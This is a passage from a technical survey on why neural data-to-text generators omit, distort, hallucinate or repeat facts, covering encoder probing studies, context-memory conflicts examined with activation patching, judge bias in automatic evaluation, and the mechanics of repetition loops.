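| BART, omissions by hand | 68 | 64 | 72 | 61 | 52 | 77 |
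| BART, distortions by hand | 44 | 70 | 68 | 47 | 45 | 47 |
| BART, automatic | 66 | 83 | 85 | 56 | 44 | 65 |
| T5, automatic | 89 | 84 | 84 | 88 | 81 | 91 |

For omissions in BART's texts, the pattern held in 68% of cases, which is clearly more than chance but leaves many exceptions. On new topics, the result was not statistically significant. Faille and colleagues suggest that BART encodes unfamiliar inputs less distinctively, which would make entities harder to tell apart. That explanation doesn't fit KELM very well, because KELM's inputs also come from outside the training data, yet they gave the highest figure of all.

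The pattern failed for distortions overall. The overall figure of 44% is lower than the figure in every other column, so it cannot be their average, and the row probably contains a mistake. The conclusion doesn't depend on that figure, because about 90% of the distortions come from the test set and KELM, where the pattern held in 45–47% of cases. A garbled name such as "Guran Ataturk" therefore doesn't seem to result from the same kind of weak signal as a missing name.

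Mentioned entities could also seem more strongly encoded simply because they occur more often in the input. Atasoy appears in four of the five triples and Turkey in only one. If the researcher replaces every occurrence of an entity, replacing Atasoy changes much more of the input, and so changes the encoding more. Generators probably seldom leave out an entity that appears in most of the triples. Repeating the comparison with a randomly initialised encoder would show how much of the 68% comes from this difference in frequency, but Faille and colleagues used that control only for their second probe.

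### Can a classifier predict the omission?

The second probe is a classifier that receives the averaged encoding of the triples together with an encoding of one entity, and predicts whether the text will mention that entity correctly. Faille and colleagues trained it on 70% of the texts and tested it on 15%, keeping the rest for choosing its settings. The test texts include omissions and distortions of entities that the probe had not seen in training. These are its F1 scores for detecting the errors, using the hand-made labels:

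| What the probe detects | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Distortions | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Either | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Entities that are not in the input at all | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The last row is the upper bound. Faille and colleagues treated an entity that is absent from the input as an extreme case of omission, and trained a separate classifier to distinguish such entities from those in the triples. The classifier's high score shows that even the averaged encoding is usually enough to identify which entities the input contains.

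A probe trained to detect omissions did no better than chance on distortions, and vice versa. Together with the first probe's results, this is good evidence that the two errors have different signatures in the encoder's output. Counting them as one type could therefore hide a cause that applies to only one of them.

Within each source of inputs, the probe distinguished omitted from mentioned entities with a balanced accuracy between 0.71 and 0.79, where chance is 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on omitted and on mentioned entities. The probe's score across all sources might come partly from recognising KELM inputs, because omissions are much more common in texts from KELM than in those from the training set. Unlike the first probe, this one also worked on new topics.

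In one of two controls to test whether the probe was really using the encoding, Faille and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The F1 score fell to 0.00 and balanced accuracy to 0.50, which means the probe classified every entity as mentioned. This control is easy to pass because shuffled labels have no pattern to learn and most entities are mentioned, so the probe will naturally predict "mentioned" every time. Hewitt and Liang's method is stricter because its random labels are consistent. The equivalent here would be to label each entity "mentioned" or "omitted" at random, keep that label in every text, and measure how well the probe could learn it.

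The other control is more convincing. Faille and colleagues replaced the encoder's weights with random ones and retrained the probe, using five random starts. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.49 and the F1 score 0.31, so the probe relies on something that the encoder learned in training.

They also tested the probe on entities that some texts mention and others omit, so the name alone doesn't determine whether an entity was omitted. Balanced accuracy was 0.74, close to the 0.77 for all entities. This is the best evidence that the probe detects something about the particular input. It isn't conclusive, because texts might omit one of these entities nine times out of ten, and identifying the entity could then still help the probe predict omission.

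*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that would settle this. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.26–0.28 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar control for omissions would shuffle the labels among different occurrences of the same entity.

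### How much do surface features explain?

If omissions followed from simple properties of the input, a probe could succeed by picking up those properties. Faille and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 12 features that require no access to the model. These features include the number of triples, where the entity first appears, how often it occurs, its length, and its frequency in the WebNLG training data.

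| F1 score on test examples | Surface features | One-layer probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Distortions | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Either | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The features and the probes were tested on different sets of examples, so small differences between their scores don't mean much. For omissions, the gap is large enough that the encoding almost certainly contains something useful beyond these 12 features. For omissions and distortions together, the surface features did about as well as the one-layer probe. The probe's highest score, 0.82, is therefore its least informative, since most of that performance is possible without looking inside the model.

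The most useful features for predicting distortions were the entity's position, how many times it occurs, whether it is a subject or an object, and the number of triples. Omissions showed no comparable pattern.

### Does it matter how the model chooses its words?

The decoding strategy might cause omissions no matter how good the encoding is. Faille and colleagues compared four strategies. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, and beam search keeps the five most promising partial texts at each step. Top-k and top-p sampling both choose words at random in proportion to their probabilities, but top-k considers only the 50 most probable words, while top-p considers the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to 0.9.

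Annotators labelled the texts from all four strategies for 500 inputs from the WebNLG test set. For each pair of strategies, Faille and colleagues then calculated the overlap in omissions by dividing the number of entities both texts omitted by the number at least one omitted. If one text omits Turkey and the award and another omits only Turkey, the overlap is 0.5.

The average overlap across the six pairs ranged from 0.53 to 0.63 for omissions and from 0.69 to 0.81 for distortions. If two strategies each omit four entities and share three of them, their overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. At that overlap, about a quarter of one strategy's omissions would not occur with the other. The ratio is undefined when neither text omits anything, and Faille and colleagues do not explain how they handled such cases. If they counted them as full agreement, the averages are too high.

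The total number of omissions changed less. The detector flagged omissions in 844 of the 1,779 test texts with greedy decoding, and in between 974 and 985 with the other strategies. Greedy decoding might therefore prevent some omissions, but the detector still flagged nearly half of its texts. Faille and colleagues are probably right that the decoding strategy is not the main cause.

This result is not evidence that the encoder loses the countries, though. The decoding strategy only chooses words using the probabilities that the decoder computes, and a decoder that gives mentions of countries very low probability would omit them under any of these strategies.

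### Is the encoder responsible?

The second probe's success is weaker evidence than it seems that the encoder causes omissions. With greedy decoding, BART's text depends only on the encoder's output and the decoder's fixed weights, so running the decoder on that output and checking which entities are missing from the text would detect omissions perfectly. This would work just as well if the encoder were flawless and the decoder caused every omission.

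A small classifier, or probe, can correctly predict that the text will omit a fact even when the encoder has not lost it. Suppose the encoder represents both Istanbul and Turkey perfectly, but the decoder tends to skip a country when the text has already named a city in it. The probe could learn to recognise inputs that contain a city and its country, and predict that the text will omit the country.

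The encoder might also mark some entities as unimportant without losing them. Training texts that leave out obvious countries could teach it to do so. The omission would then come partly from the encoder, but making the encoder preserve more information would not fix it.

The upper-bound classifier could help to separate these explanations, because it detects whether an entity is in the input, even if the text omits it. If it often missed omitted entities but reliably found mentioned ones, the encoder would probably be losing information. If it found both equally well, the information would still be there. Faille and colleagues do not report this comparison. Any failure to find an entity would also need a further check, because the classifier receives only an average of the encoder's vectors, while the decoder can attend to each one separately.

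They probed only the encoder's final output, so they cannot compare it with the decoder. A probe on the decoder's state before each word might predict omissions much better, and the point in the text where its accuracy rises could suggest when the model passes over the entity. They leave the decoder's layers for future work.

The choice of texts also limits the conclusion. An unreliable detector had flagged every hand-labelled text at least once, so the hand-labelled data included mentioned entities only from flagged texts and no omissions from texts that the detector passed as complete. This doesn't invalidate the comparison between omitted and mentioned entities, but the probes' scores may not hold for a normal sample of BART's output, where omissions are rarer and false alarms would make up a larger share of the probes' predictions.

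Tests on T5 provide some support for the results. Faille and colleagues fine-tuned the small version of T5, with 60 million parameters, and labelled its texts only automatically. The two-layer probe had an F1 score of 0.80 on T5, against 0.79 on BART with automatic labels. The first probe scored 89% on T5 but only 66% on BART. Faille and colleagues do not explain this gap, and the two models differ in both size and pre-training.

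The evidence supports the claim that, before BART writes its first word, the encoder's output contains signs of which entities the text will omit. These signs go beyond the entity's name and the surface features that Faille and colleagues tested. Many omitted entities also seem to have a weaker signal, although this finding is less certain. Neither result shows that strengthening the signal would make the text include the entity. In the French summary of a thesis containing the same study, Faille describes the encoder as "at least partially responsible". This is a reasonable hypothesis, and swapping the encoder's vectors would test it.

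### Models without a separate encoder

Decoder-only models have no separate encoder. Their closest equivalent to BART's encoding is the set of vectors at the positions of the data in the prompt. The model computes these vectors before it writes anything, and they stay the same as it writes. But the model can use the vectors from every layer when it writes, so there is no single output to probe.

The order of the data matters more in these models, because each position can use only what comes before it. In the Atasoy example, the triple about Turkey comes before the one about living in Istanbul, so the vectors for Turkey cannot reflect that the later triple makes the country redundant. If such a model omitted Turkey for that reason, signs of the omission would have to appear later in the prompt or while the model generates the text. A researcher could test this by swapping the two triples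 and probing the vectors for Turkey again.

Existing work on decoder-only models mostly probes for hallucinations. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) had the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 write restaurant descriptions from E2E data. Annotators found hallucinations in 54% of them. A probe of the model's internal states during generation detected these descriptions with an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.79 for a human expert, 0.74 for ChatGPT, and 0.71 for random guessing at the rate that maximizes F1.

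Two further experiments suggest that the probes detect a conflict between the data and the text, whatever caused it, so their success may not mean that the model detects its own hallucinations. CH-Wang and colleagues ran the finished texts through the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which had not written them, and probes on those models did about as well as probes on the model that had. They also took correct descriptions by human writers and changed the data so that the two no longer matched. A probe trained on Llama 2's own hallucinations detected these mismatches with an F1 score of 0.94.

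*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses a separate model, the observer, to read the data and the finished text. A linear probe on the observer's internal states then estimates whether the text contains unsupported statements. One probe works for six generators, including GPT-4, whose internal states are not available to outsiders. On data-to-text output, the probe scored a faulty text higher than a correct one in 86–88% of random pairs, depending on the observer. Because the probe never reads the generator's internal states, it cannot show what inside the generator caused an error.

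The same experiments also show that a model can contain information that doesn't affect its answers. Rathmayr and colleagues asked the observers directly whether each text contained anything unsupported. The smallest observer, with 3 billion parameters, ranked faulty data-to-text output above correct output in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, though a probe could read the answer from its internal states. A generator could likewise represent a fact clearly and still not mention it.

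*AbsenceBench* (2025) finds that language models are also poor at identifying information missing from a finished document. They do much better when a placeholder marks each gap, which supports the hypothesis that attention represents absence poorly. If this also applies to a model's own text as it writes, the model may have no clear signal that it has skipped a record. The benchmark does not test that, and a generator could in principle track the records it has already used.

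*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) studies omissions more directly, in summaries by four open-weight models. It intervenes on a fact in the source document and measures how much the summary depends on that fact. On 80 matched pairs of summaries, one covering a fact and one omitting it, the paper's best method scored 0.76–0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The best text-only method scored 0.64. The measure is sensitive to how a fact is worded, so a low score does not prove that the summary omits the fact's meaning. The measure would be easy to adapt to triples, where changing one fact leaves the others intact.

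## Do language models replace the data with what they remember?

A language model can contradict its input data when the data disagrees with facts it learned in pre-training. For example, if a triple gives the wrong birthplace for a famous painter, the model might write the birthplace it learned instead. Researchers call this disagreement between the prompt and the learned facts a context–memory conflict. If such conflicts cause many of the contradictions in generated text, models should make more mistakes on false data than on true data, especially about subjects they learned well.

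### A test with false and invented facts

Kochelka and colleagues tested this with facts about Czech and Slovak topics. They started from questions and answers that native speakers had written using Wikipedia, and had a language model convert them into 1,023 sets of true triples. For 912 of these, they made a counterfactual version by swapping in other real entities of the same type, and a fictional version with invented ones. Nine open-weight models expressed all 2,847 sets in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. They prompted the models to use only the triples and to keep every number and date exactly as given.

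Another language model, Kimi K3, scored each text's faithfulness from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the 912 sets that have all three versions:

| Generators | True triples | Fictional triples | Counterfactual triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

The counterfactual penalty was 0.049 points before rounding. If one counterfactual text in about 80 fell from 5 to 1 and the rest stayed the same, the penalty would be about that size, so a small average penalty can still include some serious errors.

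Data can only conflict with facts a model has learned, and models have learned relatively little about local topics. Kochelka and colleagues therefore also had each model classify every set of triples as true, fictional or counterfactual. The two large models were right 52% and 54% of the time and the small ones 33–36%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The small models had little knowledge for the data to conflict with, and their low scores come largely from Upper Sorbian, where they averaged 1.43. The penalty might be larger in a test with famous facts.

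Even so, the large models rarely changed the facts in inputs they had classified as counterfactual. Their texts averaged 4.92 for these inputs and 4.94 for inputs they had classified as true.

Llama 4 Scout, one of the medium models, provides the clearest example of a model replacing the data with what it remembers. A counterfactual triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but the model wrote the true year, 1620. In another case, it rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born. Kochelka and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned of false inputs and told the models to treat every triple as authoritative. The average score hardly changed, and Llama 4 Scout's fell by 0.19.

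### A biased judge can look like a biased generator

DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same texts and put the counterfactual penalty at 0.177, more than three times Kimi's figure. The two judges differ even more in the hallucinations they reported. The table gives the percentage of texts with at least one, grouped by how the generator itself had classified the input:

| Generators | Judge | Classified as true | Classified as fictional | Classified as counterfactual |
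|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Kimi | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Large | DeepSeek | 3.2 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| Medium | Kimi | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Medium | DeepSeek | 6.9 | 9.1 | 15.2 |
| Small | Kimi | 3.6 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Small | DeepSeek | 13.0 | 15.7 | 15.9 |

According to DeepSeek, large models hallucinate three times as often when they do not believe the data, but according to Kimi, disbelief makes almost no difference. The high figure for small models and fictional inputs is also hard to interpret, because about four fifths of those classifications come from Tiny Aya, which called most inputs fictional.

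For other errors, model size mattered much more than what the model had learned in training. Kimi marked omissions in 0.3–0.5% of the large models' texts and 7–10% of the small models'. It marked reversed relations, such as a parent described as the child, in under 1% of the large models' texts and just under 3% of the small models'. The small models also used the wrong language or copied the triples unchanged in 21–35% of their texts.

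To decide which judge to trust, Kochelka and colleagues scored 540 texts themselves while refining the judges' instructions, and another 108 as a check. They measured each judge's agreement with their own scores using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more. Kimi's agreement was 0.71 on both samples, while DeepSeek's was 0.56 on the first and 0.35 on the second.

DeepSeek was within one point of the human score for 81% of the first sample, but overall agreement doesn't show whether a judge treats the two conditions alike. A judge that scores every text half a point too low will still measure the penalty correctly, while one that scores only counterfactual texts 0.1 too low will add 0.1 to the penalty, and this error will look like a property of the generators.

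Kimi has this problem too. Its scores exceeded human scores by 0.35 for true inputs but only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. The difference between these figures is about four times the penalty measured with Kimi's scores. That difference can't simply be subtracted from the penalty, because the human-scored samples contain an unusually high share of difficult texts, but the real penalty could be zero. Researchers who compare conditions should therefore compare a judge's scores with human scores separately for each condition.

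### How activation patching works

Finding out why Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620 requires intervening inside the model, and activation patching is a standard way to do this. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents interpretability tools for non-experts, defines an activation as the vector a model holds at a given layer and position in the text. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), a study of how language models track entities, describes activation patching as swapping activations with those from a corrupted input to find the components that affect a prediction.

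A researcher could apply it to the battle as follows:

1. Give the model the triple with the date 2013 and the text up to the point where it writes "1620". Record its scores for both years.
2. Replace the battle's name with an invented one of the same length, for which the model does write "2013". Save the activations from this run.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position.
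4. Measure how far the model's preference moves towards 2013.
5. Do the same for the other layers and positions.

Let $d$ be the score for 2013 minus the score for 1620. The effect of a patch is then

$$R=\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{original}}}{d_{\text{invented}}-d_{\text{original}}}$$

where the three values of $d$ come from the patched run, the run with the real battle and the run with the invented one. If they are 1, −2 and 3, the patch closes 3/5 of the gap, and the model now writes 2013. As with the swap of encoder vectors in the Atasoy example, which is the same method applied to a larger part of the model, the researcher should also patch in the opposite direction.

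The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) cites Zhang and Nanda, who showed that using a different measure or patching method may lead to a different interpretation.

### Attention heads that favour memory or context

Researchers have used patching and related interventions to study conflicts, mostly in questions with one-word answers. Their work relies on the way a transformer builds up its prediction:

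$$x^{l}=x^{l-1}+a^{l}+m^{l}$$

Here $x^l$ is the vector at one position after layer $l$. The attention heads in that layer add $a^l$, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block adds $m^l$, which it computes from that position alone. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each head raises or lowers the score of a particular word. They can then change the heads that seem important.

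In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Models gave the remembered answer more often when the country was common in their training data, and larger models did so more often overall. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, one attention head pushed the model strongly towards the remembered capital. Multiplying the head's value vectors, the information it passes on, by −0.7 made the model use the false statement in most cases and cut remembered answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head raised remembered answers only to 50%.

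This head seems to deal with geography rather than memory in general, since the words it promotes most are largely geographical. When Yu and colleagues used the same settings on a dataset of more varied facts, the model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer false answers, and more that were neither.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests GPT-2 on prompts that state that Google developed the iPhone and then begin the same sentence again. The two attention heads that did most to favour the true answer, "Apple", attended to "Google" and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple" directly. If something similar happens in data-to-text generation, a model could write "1620" mainly because a head has stopped it from copying "2013".

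Ortu and colleagues also found that models answered from memory more often when the true and false answers had similar meanings. The largest model, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, did so in 30% of all cases but almost 45% of those with the most similar answers. The random swaps that Kochelka and colleagues used can produce implausible values, such as a battle date of 2013, so their test may understate how often models "correct" a plausible mistake in the data.

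In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) used path patching to measure what each attention head contributes. They ran the model on a false statement about a capital and saved every head's output. They then ran it again with the false capital replaced by an "unknown" token. In a third run, they used the original statement and held every head at its original output except one, which received its output from the second run. The change in the scores shows how much that head raises the score of the false capital relative to the remembered one.

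When they then switched off the heads that worked against the context, use of the context rose from 50% to 89%, averaged over eight models. Switching off the heads that worked against memory instead raised the use of memory from 50% to 94%. The heads they had found using questions about capitals also worked for questions about official languages, countries and continents. These topics are all geographical too, so the result doesn't conflict with the failure Yu and colleagues saw on more varied facts. But the method also modestly improved performance on general questions with retrieved passages, so some of the heads may have a wider role.

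*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments of Ortu and colleagues and added a newer model, Llama 3.1. The table compares the main interventions.

| Study | Model | Change inside the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia, 1.4 billion | One head reversed and weakened | Answers from context: 26% → 86% |
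| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million | Two attention weights multiplied by five | Answers from memory: 4% → 50% |
| Ortu and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion | Three attention weights multiplied by five | Answers from memory: 30% → 50% |
| Jin and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | Heads that oppose the context switched off | Answers from context: 54% → 97% |
| Dotsinski and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | One head switched off, or two strengthened | Answers from memory: 15% → 22% |

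In the older models, a few heads clearly can determine the outcome. This is causal evidence, but it explains the original answers less well, because reversing a head's output makes it do something it never does in normal use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) also notes that single heads serve several functions, so a head may be the wrong unit to study.

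Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed most of the original findings for GPT-2 and Pythia. The weak result for Llama 3.1 could mean that the model spreads the work over more heads, or that the method for finding the important heads fails on it. They also found that the two attention weights in GPT-2 mattered mainly for questions about products, whose names often contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the heads. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, GPT-2's share of remembered answers rose from 5% to 50% with no change to its internals.

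### Longer answers based on retrieved text

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) come closer to data-to-text generation in *ReDeEP*. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, where a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Their main dataset, RAGTruth, contains answers to questions, news summaries and texts written from structured data, with hallucinations marked by hand. They defined two scores for each generated word.

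The context score measures whether a head attends to parts of the context that resemble the word. It takes the 10% of context tokens to which the head attends most, averages their final vectors, and computes the cosine between this average and the vector at the current position. The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward block changes the model's prediction:

$$P^l=\text{JSD}\big(q(x^{\text{mid},l})\,\|\,q(x^l)\big)$$

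Here $x^{\text{mid},l}$ and $x^l$ are the vectors before and after the block in layer $l$, and $q$ turns each into probabilities for the next word, as if the model stopped there. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are the same and increases as they become more different.

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores for faithful responses than for hallucinated ones. Later feed-forward blocks had higher parametric knowledge scores when the model hallucinated. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model hallucinates when these blocks add too much remembered knowledge and when it loses what certain heads have copied from the context.

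Both scores are imperfect measures of what their names suggest. An unsupported word will usually resemble the context less than a supported one, whatever caused the model to write it. This may be why almost every head shows the pattern. Feed-forward blocks store facts, but they may also change the prediction for other reasons, such as grammar.

Sun and colleagues therefore also intervened on the model, adding noise to the attention of the copying heads and amplifying the later feed-forward blocks while it processed faithful responses. This reduced the probability of those responses more than the same changes to other components did. So these components matter for writing faithful text, but the test doesn't show that they malfunctioned in the responses with hallucinations.

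In a more direct test, a program strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward blocks whenever the scores indicated a likely hallucination. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o judged the resulting responses somewhat more truthful than the originals. This suggests that the balance between the copying heads and the feed-forward blocks affects hallucination, though the finding depends on an automatic judge.

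A combination of the two scores detected hallucinations slightly better than the alternatives did. For Llama 2, it ranked a response with a hallucination above a faithful one in about 75% of random pairs, against 73% for the best competing method. The main results combine all three kinds of task, so they do not show how well the explanation fits texts written from structured data.

### Do the findings apply to texts that state many facts?

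The one-word experiments don't specify which answer the model should give. Yu and colleagues point out that their prompt is ambiguous, because either the real capital or the one in the statement would be a reasonable answer. A data-to-text prompt instructs the model to follow the data. This difference, along with five or more years of progress in some cases, probably explains why GPT-2 and Pythia often ignored the context while the models that Kochelka and colleagues tested almost never did.

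How the context presents a fact can also matter a great deal. Jin and colleagues gave Llama 2 the same false capitals in a single short sentence and in a longer passage. It used them 54% of the time with the sentence but only 4% of the time with the passage. For GPT-2 XL, the rate rose from 41% with the sentence to 53% with the passage. Findings about one sentence may therefore not hold even for a paragraph with the same content, let alone for a table.

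A text with many facts can also go wrong in more ways. In the experiments with capitals, there are only two likely answers, one from memory and one from the false statement. But a basketball report can give a wrong number because the model copied another player's, an error that doesn't involve parametric knowledge. Names and dates also often span several tokens, while Ortu and colleagues kept only single-token answers. Because one error can lead to others, a researcher has to patch at the point where the text first goes wrong.

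Work on structured input is at an earlier stage. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (2026) examines structured facts written out as a sequence of words, which hides the relations between them. It hypothesizes that attention then concentrates on a small part of the input and leaves other evidence unused. The study looks for a correlation between this concentration and hallucination, so showing that one causes the other would still require an intervention.

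Triples would suit patching as well as they suit erasure. A researcher could collect many texts in which a model replaced a date with the one it remembered, and patch the heads just before each date. The researcher would also check whether the other facts in the text stay correct, since a head that restores one date might disrupt everything else. The main obstacle is that current large models rarely make this error, so finding enough cases would require a very large number of counterfactual inputs, preferably about famous events and with plausible false values.

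### Texts that contradict themselves

None of these internal studies examines generated text that contradicts itself. In the closest experiment, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL two statements about the same capital, one true and one false. The model chose the true one 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention to different parts of the input showed that it now copied the capital from the true statement instead of recalling it from the country's name. But the contradiction was in the input, and the output was a single answer.

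The basketball report in which the Utah Jazz win and the Houston Rockets later "secure the victory" is a different problem, because the model is unlikely to remember that particular game. The data gives one result, but the data, the text so far and common phrases in match reports probably compete to influence what the model writes. Measures of source and prefix contributions could suggest which of these had the most influence, and patching could test that suggestion.

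In a transformer, a researcher could stop generation just before the model names the second, wrong winner and replace the activations for the final score with those from a game that the other team won. In a separate test, they could replace the activations for the opening sentence with those from a text that names the other winner. If only the second replacement changes which team the model names, the model is relying on its own text rather than the data. If neither does, the name probably comes from a habit of phrasing.

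## Why do generators repeat themselves?

A generator can repeat itself in two ways. It may state one fact twice in different words, or it may get stuck in a loop and write the same words over and over. In both cases the model responds badly to text it has already written, but the causes may differ, and nearly all the research concerns loops.

### Stating a fact twice

Shen and colleagues tested an encoder-decoder with attention and copying on WebNLG. For one input, it wrote that Atlantic City International Airport is in Egg Harbor Township, New Jersey, then added, "It is located in Egg Harbor Township, New Jersey." Another model began its text by giving KACY as the airport's code and ended by repeating that fact, this time naming the airport before the code.

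Annotators found 26 cases of repeated facts in 140 WebNLG texts by the model with attention and copying, but only one in 120 E2E texts. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to length, because the WebNLG texts in their sample were much longer and neural networks lose track of what they wrote further back. Length may not be the whole explanation, since FORGE, the pipeline with hand-written templates, also had six cases on WebNLG. Some inputs contain overlapping triples, such as one that gives a town and another that gives its state, which make repetition more likely in any system.

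A program that fills templates can keep a list of the facts it has stated. The encoder-decoder described in *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (Shen, 2022) holds any such list only implicitly, in the decoder's running state. A transformer can attend to every earlier word, but it still has to infer, for example, that a sentence about KACY already expresses the triple about the airport's code.

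Shen and colleagues also built a model that links each phrase to a record. When they allowed it to use each record only once, repeated facts fell from 19 cases to 2. An explicit list of used records is therefore enough to prevent most of the repetition, but this doesn't establish that losing track caused it, since a ban on repetition would work whatever the cause.

### How a loop sustains itself

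Language models loop most easily when they continue a text freely. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue a story about unicorns in the Andes, and with beam search it wrote the name of a Mexican university repeatedly. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) with each decoding strategy. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

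| Decoding strategy | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling, 40 words | 0.78% |
| Top-p sampling, 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Human text | 0.28% |

Every row but the last uses the same model, so the decoding strategy matters a great deal. But greedy decoding can only loop if the model gives the repeated words the highest probability. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it occurs, even if its words are random.

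Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repetition reinforces itself. They took 3,000 sentences, a third of them random strings of words, and repeated each one up to 100 times in a language model's input. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with and without one earlier copy of "I love oranges". A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, and further copies raised it again until it levelled off near a ceiling. Because they changed only the preceding text, this is causal evidence that repetition leads to more repetition.

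With repetition, the probability of a sentence rose faster and reached a higher maximum if the sentence was probable to begin with. Greedy decoding and beam search select probable sentences, so a model that uses them writes the kind of text it is most likely to repeat.

A small calculation shows why a modest rise in probability matters. Suppose that the model has just finished a phrase and will write it again with probability $q$. If $q$ stays the same, the expected number of further copies is

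$$q+q^2+q^3+\dots=\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For a phrase of ten words, $q$ is the product of ten word probabilities:

| Probability of each word | Probability of another copy, $q$ | Expected further copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 99.5 |

With self-reinforcement, $q$ grows as the loop continues. If $q$ is 0.5 for the first extra copy, 0.8 for the second, 0.9 for the third and 0.95 from then on, the expected number of extra copies is 8.1, compared with 1 if $q$ stayed at 0.5. Half of the texts would still contain no extra copy, while a minority would have very long loops.

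These figures assume that the model samples its words. Greedy decoding is worse because it always picks the most probable word. Once each word of the repeated phrase is the most probable at its step, the loop runs until the text reaches its length limit, even if each word has a probability of only 0.4. Top-p sampling usually escapes the loop earlier, but it also becomes deterministic if one word's probability exceeds the cutoff.

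Xu and colleagues then trained the model against self-reinforcement. Their method, DITTO, repeats a training sentence many times and applies this loss to each word in each copy:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\big(1-|P_n-\lambda P_{n-1}|\big)$$

$P_n$ is the word's probability in copy $n$, and $P_{n-1}$ its probability in the previous copy. With $\lambda=0.5$, the loss is lowest when the probability halves with each copy. If a word had a probability of 0.8 in the previous copy, the target is 0.4, and a rise to 0.9 gives a loss of 0.69.

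With greedy decoding, the training reduced the share of repeated sentences from 14.5% to 2.9%, and the share of repeated four-word sequences from 44% to 22%. It also slightly improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts real text. A model can have a low repetition rate and still tend to loop. Two other training methods also reduced repetition, but their models still gave a sentence a higher probability each time it was repeated.

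### Is language itself to blame?

Self-reinforcement explains how a loop continues, but not why the model learned to behave this way. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blame the way words follow one another in ordinary language. They first simplify the generator to a Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the one before. Let $B_{ij}$ be the probability that word $j$ follows word $i$. If $B$ is the table of these probabilities, the entries on the diagonal of $B^k$ give the chance of being back at the same word after $k$ steps. A loop makes the same round trip twice, which leads to their measure of repetition:

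$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The vocabulary has $n$ words and $\zeta$ is the share of nonzero entries in $B$, so $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word. When more words can follow each word, the text is less likely to repeat the same sequence.

In a language of two words where each word always follows the other, $\zeta n$ is 1 and every term of the sum is 2, so $R$ is infinite. Greedy decoding produces this pattern because it leaves each word only one successor. If either word can come next with probability 0.5, $\zeta n$ is 2, the terms are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and $R$ is 1.

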